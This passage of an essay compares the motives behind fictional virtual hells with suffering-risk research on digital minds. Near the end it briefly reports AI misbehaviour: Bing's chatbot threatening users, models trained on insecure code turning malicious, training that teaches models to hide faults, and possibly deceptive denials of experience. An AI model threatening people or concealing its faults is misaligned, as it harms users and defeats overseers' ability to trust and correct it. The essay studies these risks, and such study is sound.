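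Rolo tells all this to a visitor, Nish, who turns out to be Clayton's daughter. She has poisoned Rolo's water. As he dies, she moves his mind into her father's hologram, pulls the lever, and hangs the resulting keyring from her car's mirror. Then she burns the museum down. Nish's mother killed herself after seeing what had become of Clayton, but a copy of her survives inside Nish's head and tells Nish she has done well.

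Nish's revenge also fits Buhler's definition of sadism, at least towards Rolo, since she could have stopped him for good without making the keyring. TV Obsessive asks whether viewers should be cheering, and whether they watch *Black Mirror* for the same reasons that people visited the museum. Viewers have the excuse that the actor wasn't really hurt. Nish's fire doesn't reach the keyrings that earlier visitors took home. Even if she found them, she might not be able to end the suffering of the copies inside, since, as Reactor notes, the United Nations in this fictional world has made it illegal to delete copies, presumably to protect them.

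### Veppers's hosting business

The owner of a hell may not care what happens inside it. In *Surface Detail*, Joiler Veppers, the richest man in his civilisation, makes part of his fortune by housing the computers that run other species' Hells. Over a century he has moved about 70 percent of all Hells onto his country estate. He is paid whether his customers want to frighten the living or fulfil a scripture.

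Veppers would presumably rent out the same machines to run a heaven if it paid as well, and he doesn't want the Hells to continue once they stop making money. If the anti-hell side wins the War in Heaven, his contracts will be worthless, yet he can't get out of them. He therefore secretly arranges an attack on his own estate to destroy the Hells and blame the Culture. Although he doesn't care about the inmates, his plan does more to free them than decades of simulated war.

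He repeatedly rapes Lededje Y'breq, a woman he owns as a slave, and murders her when she tries to escape. But the hosting business doesn't depend on his cruelty. Someone who wasn't cruel and never asked what the machines were for could run it just as well.

Distance makes such work easier. In the experiments in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (2026), participants used a machine that seemed to crush ladybirds on a conveyor belt. They had to kill at least two and could kill up to ten, though the switch only operated a noisemaker. They felt less bad about the killing when they were more remote from it. Veppers is even more remote, since he doesn't operate the Hells and never has to see or hear an inmate.

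An owner who wants only money should be the easiest of the three to stop, because somebody can buy him out. If a hell earns him £10 million a year and he could get 5 percent on his money elsewhere, £200 million would leave him no worse off. Britain did something like this when it abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833. The government set aside £20 million, about 40 percent of its annual spending, for the slave owners and gave the enslaved people nothing.

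Payments of this kind could encourage other people to build hells to sell, much as ransoms encourage kidnapping. Britain reduced that risk by outlawing slavery at the same time, having already banned the slave trade in 1807. The species that paid Veppers would also still want their Hells after a buyout, and could look for another host unless somebody changed their minds or stopped them.

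## Side effects: suffering that nobody wanted

Veppers didn't care whether the inmates of his Hells suffered, but his customers wanted them to. In some other stories, nobody wants the suffering. The builders want sales or a clever machine, and the minds they create suffer because preventing it would be expensive or slow, or because nobody thinks about it.

### A town on a table top

In Frederik Pohl's *The Tunnel Under the World* (1955), Guy Burckhardt wakes up screaming every morning from a dream of an explosion, and the date is always 15 June. The explosion really happened, at the chemical plant in his town, Tylerton, and killed 21,000 people, including him. A businessman called Dorchin then copied the minds of the dead into tiny robots, rebuilt the town on a table top and rented it to advertisers. All day his staff test slogans for freezers and cigarettes on the residents. At midnight,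 maintenance crews erase the residents' memories of the day so that the staff can test different slogans on the same people in the morning.

Burckhardt estimates what the business is worth. If a hundred companies each spend $20 million to $30 million a year on advertising, saving a tenth of that would save them $200 million to $300 million a year in total. Dorchin might charge them 10 or 20 percent of the savings, which would earn him about $950 to $2,860 a year per resident.

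Dorchin knows that the residents have feelings. When Burckhardt reaches the edge of the table and sees a gigantic hand coming towards him, Dorchin remarks that it must have been quite a shock, and then has him reset. When another resident begs not to be punished, Dorchin sounds almost surprised and asks, "How?" Punishment is no use to him because the residents will have forgotten it by morning.

Dorchin had less painful ways to do market research. A report on his desk gives a forecast an 80 percent chance of being within half of one per cent of the true result. If that means half a percentage point, a pollster could match it with a random sample of about 16,400 people. But people don't always buy what they tell pollsters they would. Dorchin could also have used volunteers, like his employee April Horn, who was nearly sixty and eagerly accepted a beautiful young robot body. Horn explains that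 "the dead can't say no", but volunteers could, and they would also know that they were in a test.

Even in Tylerton, Dorchin could probably have got rid of the nightmare, since crews who can erase a whole day from memory could presumably erase the explosion too. If every resident has some version of the dream, together they wake from their own deaths about 7.7 million times a year, and this doesn't help to sell products. Burckhardt's dream puts him in a bad mood all day, so it may even distort the results of the advertising tests.

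### The factory-farming comparison

Researchers who study s-risks often compare such suffering to factory farming. Baumann argues that the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products happens to make animals miserable, and that future technology could repeat the pattern on a much larger scale.

Preventing some of this misery would cost little per animal. The economists William Matthews and Daniel Sumner reported in 2015 that eggs from American aviaries cost about 36 percent more to produce than eggs from conventional cages. If caged eggs cost a dollar a dozen to produce and a hen lays 25 dozen a year, keeping her in an aviary instead costs an extra $9 a year. Hens suffer some pain in aviaries too. Many shoppers who would never hurt a hen themselves still buy the cheaper eggs.

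Suffering software might be easier to ignore than a suffering hen, because a visitor to a data centre would see only racks of computers. But it might also be cheaper to help. Each hen needs her own space, whereas an engineer who worked out how to make one program content could copy the improvement to all the others. If the work cost $1 million and the firm ran a billion copies, the cost would be a tenth of a cent per copy.

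### A city built to replace pollsters

Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964) moves the market research into a computer. In its future, the law requires people to stop and answer pollsters' questions, and about a quarter of all jobs involve polling (Switchel Philosopher, *Simulacron-3*, 2019). A company builds a simulated city of 10,000 people so that it can study reactions without bothering the public. The company's head, Siskin, also wants the machine to present him as the ideal presidential candidate (Yoke, *Counterfeit World by Daniel F. Galouye*, 2019).

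Doug Hall, who runs the simulator, discovers that his own world is also a simulation, which people in a higher world built for the same sort of research. They kill his predecessor for working this out, try to kill Hall, and finally prepare to shut his world down.

Hall's world isn't especially miserable, and the worst thing its builders plan to do is end it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that destroying something as complex as a person might be especially wrong if it is one of a kind. A backup might therefore make deleting a simulated person less serious, but it wouldn't reduce his pain.

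The builders could have avoided the suffering by continuing to ask real people questions. They could also have kept Hall's world running after it stopped being useful, if they were willing to pay for the computer.

### Mind crime

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a similar danger from advanced AI "mind crime". LessWrong defines this as an AI doing moral harm through its own thinking, for example because its thoughts contain trillions of suffering conscious beings. EA Forum lists two other catastrophic failures from the book, in which an AI could achieve its goals in a way its programmers never intended or turn much of the accessible universe into infrastructure for pursuing those goals.

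The AI could commit mind crime just by trying to make good predictions. Suppose it has to give a widow bad news and needs to predict her reaction. A crude model based on other widows would give a rough answer, and adding her memories and temperament would improve it. To predict her exact words, the AI might have to work out, step by step, how the news affects her, and at some level of detail the model itself might grieve. If the AI tests 10,000 wordings for each of 100 remarks, and each test lasts a minute for the model, it creates nearly two years of experience to prepare for one conversation.

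Arbital lists other ways this could happen. An AI might simulate alien civilisations that could be simulating it, use conscious subagents to do part of its thinking, or run conscious models of its own possible future selves.

A prediction doesn't always need this much detail. Astronomers predict eclipses without making a moon. A detailed copy of a person would take a lot of computing power, so an efficient AI would use a cruder model whenever it was good enough. Its designers could also forbid models above a certain level of detail, but nobody knows where to set the limit. Unlike an interrogator who copies a suspect, they might not know that a model was a person.

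*Law without law* (2017) argues that, under its theory of physics, starting a simulation doesn't bring an observer into existence and shutting it down doesn't kill one. It then asks whether torturing a simulated observer would make anyone more likely to suffer. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which discusses a similar theory, warns against concluding that switching off a simulated mind is harmless, because that conclusion requires further premises about consciousness and welfare.

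### Famine in "Crystal Nights"

In Greg Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008), the billionaire Daniel Cliff owns an extraordinarily fast processor and believes that whoever first creates powerful AI will rule everyone else. He plans to evolve it. Julie Dehghani, the researcher he most wants to hire, tells him that evolution is "about failure and death" and leaves. Cliff hires Lucien Crace instead, and they fill a simulated planet, Sapphire, with crab-like creatures called Phites.

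Cliff and Lucien blight the Phites' crops to make them plan and communicate. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Cliff considers giving them a quicker death, but Lucien objects that it would cut short a "period of intense motivation", and Cliff drops the idea. He tells himself that their suffering is shallow. After the Phites begin to talk, Cliff finds the word "grief" in an index of their conversations and orders an end to death on Sapphire.

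Cliff and Lucien were counting on hunger to make the Phites think, but they had no use for the Phites' grief, which was a side effect.

Cliff knew of a gentler method from the start. Dehghani's robots played with coloured blocks alongside human infants and learned to speak from adult volunteers. She thought it better to take a thousand years and do it properly, but Cliff wanted results in his lifetime. Even after he abolishes death, he makes the Phites infertile to save space and keeps food scarce so they will go on inventing. One of them, Primo, asks why he didn't wait for a bigger computer or leave the work to his grandchildren. Cliff answers that a war is coming. Lucien later calls the war a fantasy and says he took the job for the money.

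### Learning from pain

Lucien's argument for hunger resembles one of Baumann's worries, that learning may work better with negative signals, since evolution gave animals pain. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel imagined an AI creating worker programs that learn from suffering, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

The surgeon Paul Brand had leprosy patients who had lost the feeling in their hands and kept injuring them, so his team gave them sensors that replaced pain with a milder warning when the pressure became dangerous. Patients often ignored the warnings. The team tried electric shocks instead, but patients switched the system off when they wanted to do something that would trigger it. Brand concluded that a warning has to hurt and that the patient must not be able to turn it off. He couldn't redesign his patients to heed a milder warning, but a programmer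 can write software that never ignores one.

Programmers already train software with numerical rewards, some of them negative, but a negative reward need not cause pain. Suppose a program must choose between option A, which scores −2 at every step, and option B, which scores −1. Each step counts 9/10 as much as the one before, so the totals are −20 and −10, and the program chooses B. If the programmer adds 3 to every score, the totals become 10 and 20, and the program still chooses B, although all the scores are now positive. The change can affect the program's behavior if it controls when the task ends, because it may prolong the task to collect more points. If some learning programs do suffer, changing the sign of their rewards may not help them.

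*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) suggests that a benevolent simulator could turn off its subjects' experience during intense pain and leave them with false memories of it. On Sapphire, this would work only if Phites who felt nothing searched for food as hard as Phites who felt hungry. In that case, Cliff would never have needed the Phites to feel hunger. He would also have to know which of their brain processes produced feeling.

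### Sentient systems without a voice

Daniel also worried that the first artificially sentient beings might be "voiceless", or unable to communicate in written language. People could then make enormous numbers of them suffer without noticing. The Phites start out voiceless. Cliff has access to their brains all along, but he stops the deaths only on the night he can first read what they are saying. Later the Phites redesign their brains and adopt a language that his staff can't translate, so he can no longer understand most of them.

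Being able to complain doesn't always stop the suffering. Burckhardt complains directly to the man responsible, who has Burckhardt's memory of the complaint erased by the next morning.

Real AI has developed in a different order from the one Daniel feared. Language models could write fluently about loneliness and pain before anyone had good evidence that they felt either. They learn this from human writing, and companies then train them in how to talk about themselves, so what they say is weak evidence either way. A system that only steers a robot can't describe its experience at all. In 2025 Cameron Berg and colleagues reported that language models often described having experiences when prompted to attend to their own processing. In one model, suppressing internal features linked to deception made such reports more common. The model's usual denials could therefore be a kind of pretence,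 but the same features may also affect other things.

### Whether software can suffer

These s-risk arguments depend on three assumptions: that software can have experiences, that some of those experiences would be unpleasant, and that people would have reasons to build the kinds of software that have them. Someone could accept the first and reject the others.

Daniel said in 2017 that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports 2025 forecasts in which the median expert thought it 90 percent likely that computers could have subjective experience, and about 50 percent likely that some would by 2050. People who choose to study digital minds may be more inclined than others to believe in them.

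The neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees. In a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, he argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and so is unlikely to arise from computation alone. People on his side often point out that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and their opponents reply that a simulated calculator really does add. They disagree largely about whether simulating pain, like simulating addition, produces the real thing. If Seth is right, neither the Phites nor uploads feel anything.

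Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers check AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. But those theories are disputed. That same year, a large experiment tested two of the leading ones against each other, and the results challenged both.

In 2026 Derek Shiller and colleagues published a statistical model that combines many views of consciousness. Under this model, the evidence was against consciousness in language models from 2024, but not decisively, and the evidence against consciousness in simpler programs was much stronger. The philosopher Tom McClelland argued in 2025 that the evidence doesn't justify a confident answer either way. He also stressed that a conscious system might not be able to suffer, because it might have no experiences that felt good or bad.

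### Whether these places are hells

The strict definition depends on the builder's purpose, so Tylerton isn't a virtual hell, even if we ignore that its residents are robots. Dorchin would be just as happy if they slept well. Galouye's simulated city isn't one either. Sapphire does qualify during the famines, because Cliff and Lucien deliberately starved the Phites and chose not to shorten their deaths, although neither man wished them harm.

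Philosophers make a similar distinction about war. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people next door, would be glad if they all survived, whereas a pilot who bombs a city to terrify its people needs some of them to die. Many philosophers think the second pilot does something worse, even if the same number of people die. Cliff needed Phites to go hungry, much as the second pilot needs people to die.

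The inmates have good reason to object to such a narrow definition. Anyone choosing a simulation to live in would care much more about how much it hurt, and for how long, than about the builder's intentions. But intentions do affect what might persuade the builder to stop. Learning that the Phites could grieve was enough to make Cliff stop the deaths, but it would have pleased a sadist. Dorchin already knows what he is doing to Burckhardt, so to stop him, somebody would have to make the nightmares cost him money.

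### Why fiction seldom makes them hells

Most stories about virtual hells have a judge or tormentor for readers to hate and the hero to confront. But when Burckhardt points a gun at the man behind Tylerton, he finds a businessman who bears him no ill will. Galouye does supply a villain. According to Yoke, Hall is an electronic copy of the operator who controls his world, and the operator has become a sadist. Jinx, a woman from the higher world who loves Hall, arranges for the operator to die in his place. The sadist is gone, but the people of the higher world have as much use for market research as before.

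The 1973 film of the novel, *World on a Wire*, shows how easily the people running a simulation can distance themselves from its inhabitants. Before he learns that he is simulated too, the hero watches the simulated city on a bank of television screens and says its inhabitants are "like people on TV dancing for us" (quoted in Criterion's *World on a Wire*).

Stories about suffering also tend to need a victim who understands what is happening and can talk about it. Burckhardt finds out only because he is under an upturned boat in his cellar when the crews come to erase his memory. "Lena" has no such character, and its encyclopedia style leaves readers to work out the horror. Egan tells "Crystal Nights" from Cliff's point of view. Kimberley Lundstrom observes, in a review reprinted in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), that unlike most stories about artificial intelligence, it doesn't focus on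 the creatures' plight. The tribes that starve have no names. The only Phite with a name is Primo, and Cliff's software suggested it because he couldn't think of one.

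## How fiction's motives compare with the pathways in suffering-risk research

Dorchin fits easily into s-risk research, where a standard worry is that a business will make minds suffer because that is the cheapest way to get something else. Other builders of fictional hells are harder to fit into that research.

Baumann lists economic production, information gathering and entertainment as sources of incidental s-risks, which are by-products of some other goal. For agential s-risks, which come from someone who wants to do harm, he lists sadism, hatred, retributivism, and threats that enemies make as a conflict escalates. Natural s-risks have no builder, so virtual hells can't be among them.

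| Motive | Example | Role of the suffering | Baumann's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The Pavulean Hell | Means | No clear place |
| Criminal sentencing | O'Brien's twenty years | Means if the court wants to deter, end if it wants retribution | Agential if the punishment is excessive |
| Retribution and revenge | Joe's copy, AM's captives | End | Agential |
| Interrogation | Kovacs in the clinic | Means | Incidental, as information gathering |
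| Coercion | Greta's copy | Means | Agential, if it counts as a threat in a conflict |
| Entertainment | Clayton's copy | End for sadists, side effect for other visitors | Agential for sadists, otherwise incidental |
| Profit | Veppers's hosting business | Side effect for the owner | Incidental |
| Side effect | Tylerton | Side effect | Incidental |

Suffering as an end corresponds to the agential class, and suffering as a side effect to the incidental class. Suffering as a means can fit either class or neither.

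### Motives that fit badly

Baumann's examples of information gathering are experiments on sentient creatures and an AI that runs simulations to learn how people behave. Such studies don't usually require the subjects to suffer. But the men who burn Kovacs's feet need him to be in pain, and a scientist testing a painkiller learns nothing from an animal that isn't in pain. Catherine's interrogation of Brandon Wan fits the incidental class much better, because his panic only spoils her attempts.

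Entertainment is also a mixture. Baumann mentions gladiator fights and public executions. Some Romans may have gone to admire the fighting, but the crowd at an execution came to see someone die, and some of them might have been disappointed if the death looked painless. The Black Museum moves from one class towards the other as protests drive away everyone except the sadists, although the lever and the shocks stay the same.

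In his beginner's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni classes slavery as incidental, except for corporal punishment, because slaveholders mostly did not intend the suffering they caused. By that distinction, the tedium Greta's copy suffers from making toast forever is incidental, but the six months in the white room are comparable to corporal punishment. DiGiovanni also counts harm that AI systems do to one another in a conflict as agential, even if none of them wants the harm for its own sake. By that reasoning, torturing a prisoner to get a name is agential harm too.

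A simple test would be whether the plan would fail if the victims felt nothing. Matt's plan and the one in Kovacs's clinic would fail, but Dorchin could still sell his advertising tests. If the plans that would fail were classed as agential, interrogation by torture would no longer count as incidental.

Deterrence is hard to classify even under this test, because a virtual hell deters people as long as they believe in it, regardless of what the inmates feel, yet the Pavulean operators hurt their inmates on purpose. The nearest item on Baumann's list is threats, but he means threats between enemies trying to make each other yield, whereas the Pavulean government is threatening its own citizens. DiGiovanni mentions deterrence only to distinguish it from retribution, which he describes as the wish for wrongdoers to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires.

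One possible reason for the gap is that an effective deterrent has few victims. But a large civilisation could still have many. A hell that deterred 99.99 percent of a population of one trillion would hold 100 million inmates.

Some species in *Surface Detail* build a hell to make scripture come true, a motive that doesn't fit the list either. The builders need not be sadistic, vengeful or at war. They could fall under Baumann's "unknown agential s-risks", in which future agents do harm for reasons nobody has anticipated. Banks described this motive eight years before Baumann's typology appeared, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* now treats it as a serious possibility. In a footnote, Althaus and his co-authors cite the novel and say that although much of it is implausible, some of its political, economic and religious motives for digital hells "aren't completely implausible".

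### Greta's copy and the scale of an s-risk

Daniel opened his 2017 talk by describing the confinement of Greta's copy, and then said that the story came from a television episode. The story showed that severe suffering doesn't require evil intent, and it introduced his audience to the idea that artificial minds might be able to suffer.

By his definition, the episode itself was not an s-risk, because Greta's copy suffers severely but is only one individual. Following Bostrom, he measured risks by their scope, or how many individuals they affect, and their severity, or how bad the outcome is for each one. A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Being tortured for the rest of one's life is arguably more severe, but the scope is the same. An s-risk is extreme in both scope and severity.

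Greta's copy spends a little over half a year alone, which is far smaller in scale than an s-risk. Suppose an s-risk meant 8 trillion years of misery every year, a thousand times the total that the eight billion people now alive live through annually. This is a low threshold because it ignores animals. It would still take about 14 trillion confinements like hers each year to reach it. If each one took Matt five seconds, the work would require about ten million people doing his job full-time, though software could replace them all.

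About 15,000 cookies left on all year at the police officer's setting would reach the same total. Most fictional hells fall far short of an s-risk because they have few inmates, but a society with the technology in "White Christmas" could reach that scale with one warehouse of cookies.

If each mind soon breaks down, speed matters less and the number of minds matters more. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that the ability to create vast numbers of new individuals is a basic risk factor for s-risks. If the number of individuals were fixed, their lives could still be long and horrible, but the total suffering would be limited. A hell that takes only the dead can't grow faster than people die. The keyrings in "Black Museum" have no such limit, because Rolo can make another copy of Clayton for every customer.

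### Whether intended harm is the main danger

Daniel considered evil intent only a tiny part of suffering risk. He expected his audience to object that a universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that it would come about only if somebody aimed at it, and that hardly anybody would. He agreed that people were very unlikely to create an AI whose ultimate goal was suffering, or to make large numbers of suffering AIs on purpose. But he was more worried about minds that couldn't complain, an AI that caused suffering in pursuit of some unrelated goal, and conflict. Ordinary motives are enough for all of these, and he pointed out that most wars, and factory farming, don't come from a wish to make anyone suffer.

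Althaus and colleagues accept that natural and accidental harms still dominate today, but they expect this to change. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800, largely because people have learned to prevent them. A civilisation with far greater powers could remove most of the suffering that nobody wanted, and what remained would depend on what powerful people or machines valued. Intended harm would then "plausibly become the dominant source" of suffering.

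Factory farming is a serious problem for this argument. By the figures in DiGiovanni's guide, the number of land animals people kill for meat each year rose as much as sevenfold between 1970 and 2020. Better technology reduced the suffering people cared about, mostly their own, but multiplied suffering they didn't care enough to prevent. Future owners of software that suffers may care no more about it than most shoppers care about farmed hens.

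A reader commenting on the essay on the EA Forum made a related objection about wild animals. He estimated that their suffering is already between a thousand and a million billion times worse than any ideological atrocity so far. He asked why a desire to kill one's enemies should influence the distant future more than a desire to preserve nature, suffering included, for its beauty.

Althaus replied that people who love nature don't love the pain in it. They might accept nature without the pain, or accept payment to let someone remove it. A fanatic who believes his enemies ought to suffer would refuse both. Althaus added that wild animal suffering on Earth's present scale isn't an s-risk, and that to make it one, somebody would have to spread animals to other stars and insist that they go on suffering.

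Payment could work with an owner like Veppers, who doesn't care either way and would accept a good enough offer, but only if somebody knows about the suffering and wants to pay. Nature lovers may also be harder to satisfy than Althaus hopes. He concedes that they would probably dislike having tiny robots look after the animals, and DiGiovanni warns that people who value untouched nature might think spreading it was worth the extra suffering.

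DiGiovanni writes that an s-risk from forced digital labour is unlikely by default if it turns out to be very easy to build useful minds that don't suffer. If it is hard, some owners won't make the effort, and the ordinary motives Daniel describes could do enormous damage.

Whether deliberate or accidental hells deserve more concern also depends on how much worse the deliberate ones would be. If deliberate hells are 100 times less likely, they have to be more than 100 times as bad to deserve more concern. They might be that bad, because a person who wants suffering will try to get as much of it as possible out of every computer, whereas Dorchin gains nothing by making the nightmares worse. Nobody has a trustworthy estimate of the relative likelihood or the relative severity.

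History doesn't settle whether intended harm matters more than accidental harm. Althaus and colleagues found that fanatical ideology was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest mass killings since 1800. A critic called the method circular because the list included only intentional killing. Althaus replied, reasonably, that people can kill intentionally without being fanatics, and that greed was the main motive in King Leopold's Congo. But the list leaves out accidental famines and pandemics, so it can't show that intended harm matters more, and Althaus agrees that hunger, disease and old age caused the vast majority of deaths in the period.

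The two sides are closer than they sound, because they disagree about how to classify harm done in a conflict. Daniel counts it among the dangers that don't need evil intent, since Matt or an army may hurt people only to get what they want. Althaus and colleagues count threats as a main source of *agential* s-risks. If two AI systems filled a galaxy with tormented hostages to blackmail each other, both sides could cite the case as support for their view.

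Fiction and suffering-risk research still differ on people who want suffering for itself. Defending *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on LessWrong, one of the researchers contrasted fanatics with "pure conquerors", who would have no reason to inflict eternal suffering and might be open to compromise. But a conqueror could still find a hell useful as a threat.

### Malicious traits in AI models

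Daniel gave his talk for the Foundational Research Institute, which is now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. According to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the group is mainly concerned with the deliberate creation of suffering. Its experimental work used to concentrate on conflicts between AI systems. The group now also considers why an AI might want to cause suffering outside a conflict, so it pays more attention to spite, sadism and punitiveness.

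This can be consistent with Daniel's belief that people are unlikely to build a malicious AI on purpose, because they might build one by accident. DiGiovanni describes several ways this could happen. Training might favour a preference for harming others, as evolution sometimes did in humans. An AI might also pick up vengefulness from human writing. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, and DiGiovanni suggests it may have been imitating such writing.

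A third possibility, the "near miss", has no counterpart in the stories of Greta or the Pavuleans. Most possible AI goals are indifferent to suffering, so an AI with a randomly mistaken goal probably wouldn't try to increase it. But a single mistake could make an AI designed to reduce suffering increase it instead. OpenAI made a harmless mistake of this kind in 2019. Its researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as it could.

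A hell built by such an AI would be hard to classify, because the AI would want the suffering but its makers would have wanted to prevent it.

The Center studies these traits as parts of personas because training that brings out one trait may bring out the others too, as happened with the models that learned to write insecure code. Developers can test a model in only a limited range of situations, so knowing which traits are likely to turn up elsewhere would help them. They also can't always train a bad trait away directly. If they tell a model to behave perfectly but accidentally reward its mistakes, they may make it worse or teach it to hide its faults.

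The group chose this subject because no single path to catastrophe seems especially likely to its researchers, so they want to learn things that would be useful on many paths. If an AI ends up with the wrong goals, they would much rather it be indifferent to people than hate them.

The best objection is that a dangerous AI may not resemble a human character. In a footnote, the group grants that its account probably fits models trained to follow instructions better than models trained by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. AI companies now do a lot of the second kind of training. If a future AI became ruthless because training rewarded it, it might have little in common with a human sadist, and studying human-like personas might not reveal the danger.

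In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the Center on Long-Term Risk still described its research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems, but it also planned to hire one to three more researchers for the persona work.

### What stories are good evidence for

A single believable story can refute the claim that only a sadist would build a hell. Daniel Cliff, for example, starves the Phites because he is in a hurry. But even a large number of stories can't show how common each motive would be, because writers choose motives that make good stories.

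The distortion could be large. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible hells, 900 are side effects of some dull business and 100 are the work of a tormentor. If writers can make a story out of half the tormentors but only one in a hundred of the businesses, they will produce 50 stories about tormentors and 9 about businesses. Tormentors would then appear in about 85 percent of the stories, though they built only 10 percent of the hells.

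Detail is also misleading because each added detail makes a story more vivid but gives the prediction another way to be wrong. A scenario with ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, has only about an 11 percent chance of coming true in full. Daniel told his audience that Greta's story would almost certainly not happen as they had just seen it, and that the same was true of any other future they could imagine.

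Availability bias is the tendency to judge something likely because examples come easily to mind. Baumann tried to guard against this bias by sketching many scenarios briefly instead of describing one at length. He warned that all the scenarios on his list together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks.

Daniel worried that the same bias would instead make people underestimate s-risks, because nobody can remember a disaster that has never happened, and so it seems less likely than it is. He and Baumann can both be right. A person who has never thought about simulated suffering may give it too little weight, then watch "White Christmas" and give too much weight to the particular scenario of vindictive policemen tormenting cookies.

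Fiction can also make a danger seem ridiculous. Daniel recalled that ten years before his talk, people often dismissed worries about superintelligent AI as worries about *The Terminator*. He risked the same dismissal by opening his talk with *Black Mirror*.

To illustrate how hard prediction is, Baumann says that medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb. In *The World Set Free* (1914), the novelist H. G. Wells described wars fought with "atomic bombs" 31 years before anyone built one. He got details wrong, as his bombs keep exploding for days and airmen drop them by hand, but he was right that a single bomb could ruin a city. Stories about virtual hells may likewise be useful for identifying a real danger, even if they get the details wrong.

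### Whether discussing sadism could spread it

The physicist Leo Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932. The next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes real atomic bombs possible. He later said he knew what his idea would mean because he had read Wells, and he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The novel may have helped inspire the bomb, but it also helped Szilard see the danger early.

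Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, has a similar worry about research on sadism. It seems very unlikely to him that anyone would ever create suffering on a vast scale out of sadism, so drawing attention to the possibility might give somebody the idea, and efforts to prevent such an outcome could make it more likely. He suggests using historical evidence and experiments to test whether sadism and similar traits become more common once they become well known. Buhler wrote the post in 2024 and says it may not reflect his current views.

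He studies sadism anyway because, as he argues in *Understanding Sadism* (2025), learning how it evolved in humans might show how it could arise in advanced AI and how to prevent that. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues that a lasting rise in sadism, especially among the most powerful, seems a reliable sign of more suffering to come, so it is worth reducing even if nobody can predict exactly what the sadists would do. That work would be hard to do without discussing sadism.

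In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie listed ideas that might make human extinction more likely, including the belief that one ought to carry out a threat of revenge. Knutsson thinks that ideas favourable to revenge and to carrying out threats could plausibly increase s-risks too. He suggests that a longer list might include enthusiasm for "a flourishing science-fiction civilisation", a description that fits the Culture. But he says this obviously doesn't mean that anyone should silence these ideas, since an idea can increase one risk and still do more good than harm.

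It is also rather late to keep quiet about these motives, since preachers have described hell for centuries and *Black Mirror* has a far larger audience than any research group. A scholarly article about why people might want a hell adds little to what a would-be tormentor can already find, though instructions for building one would add more. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) is developing ways to judge whether its projects, including the persona research, might do more harm than good.

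Buhler's worry applies more literally to AI models, because they learn from what people write, including stories about cruel machines. In 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported that language models behaved worse after training on extra text about misbehaving AI, and better after training on extra text about AI that behaved well. Developers worried about the influence of Ellison's AM could therefore add stories about kinder machines to the training text.
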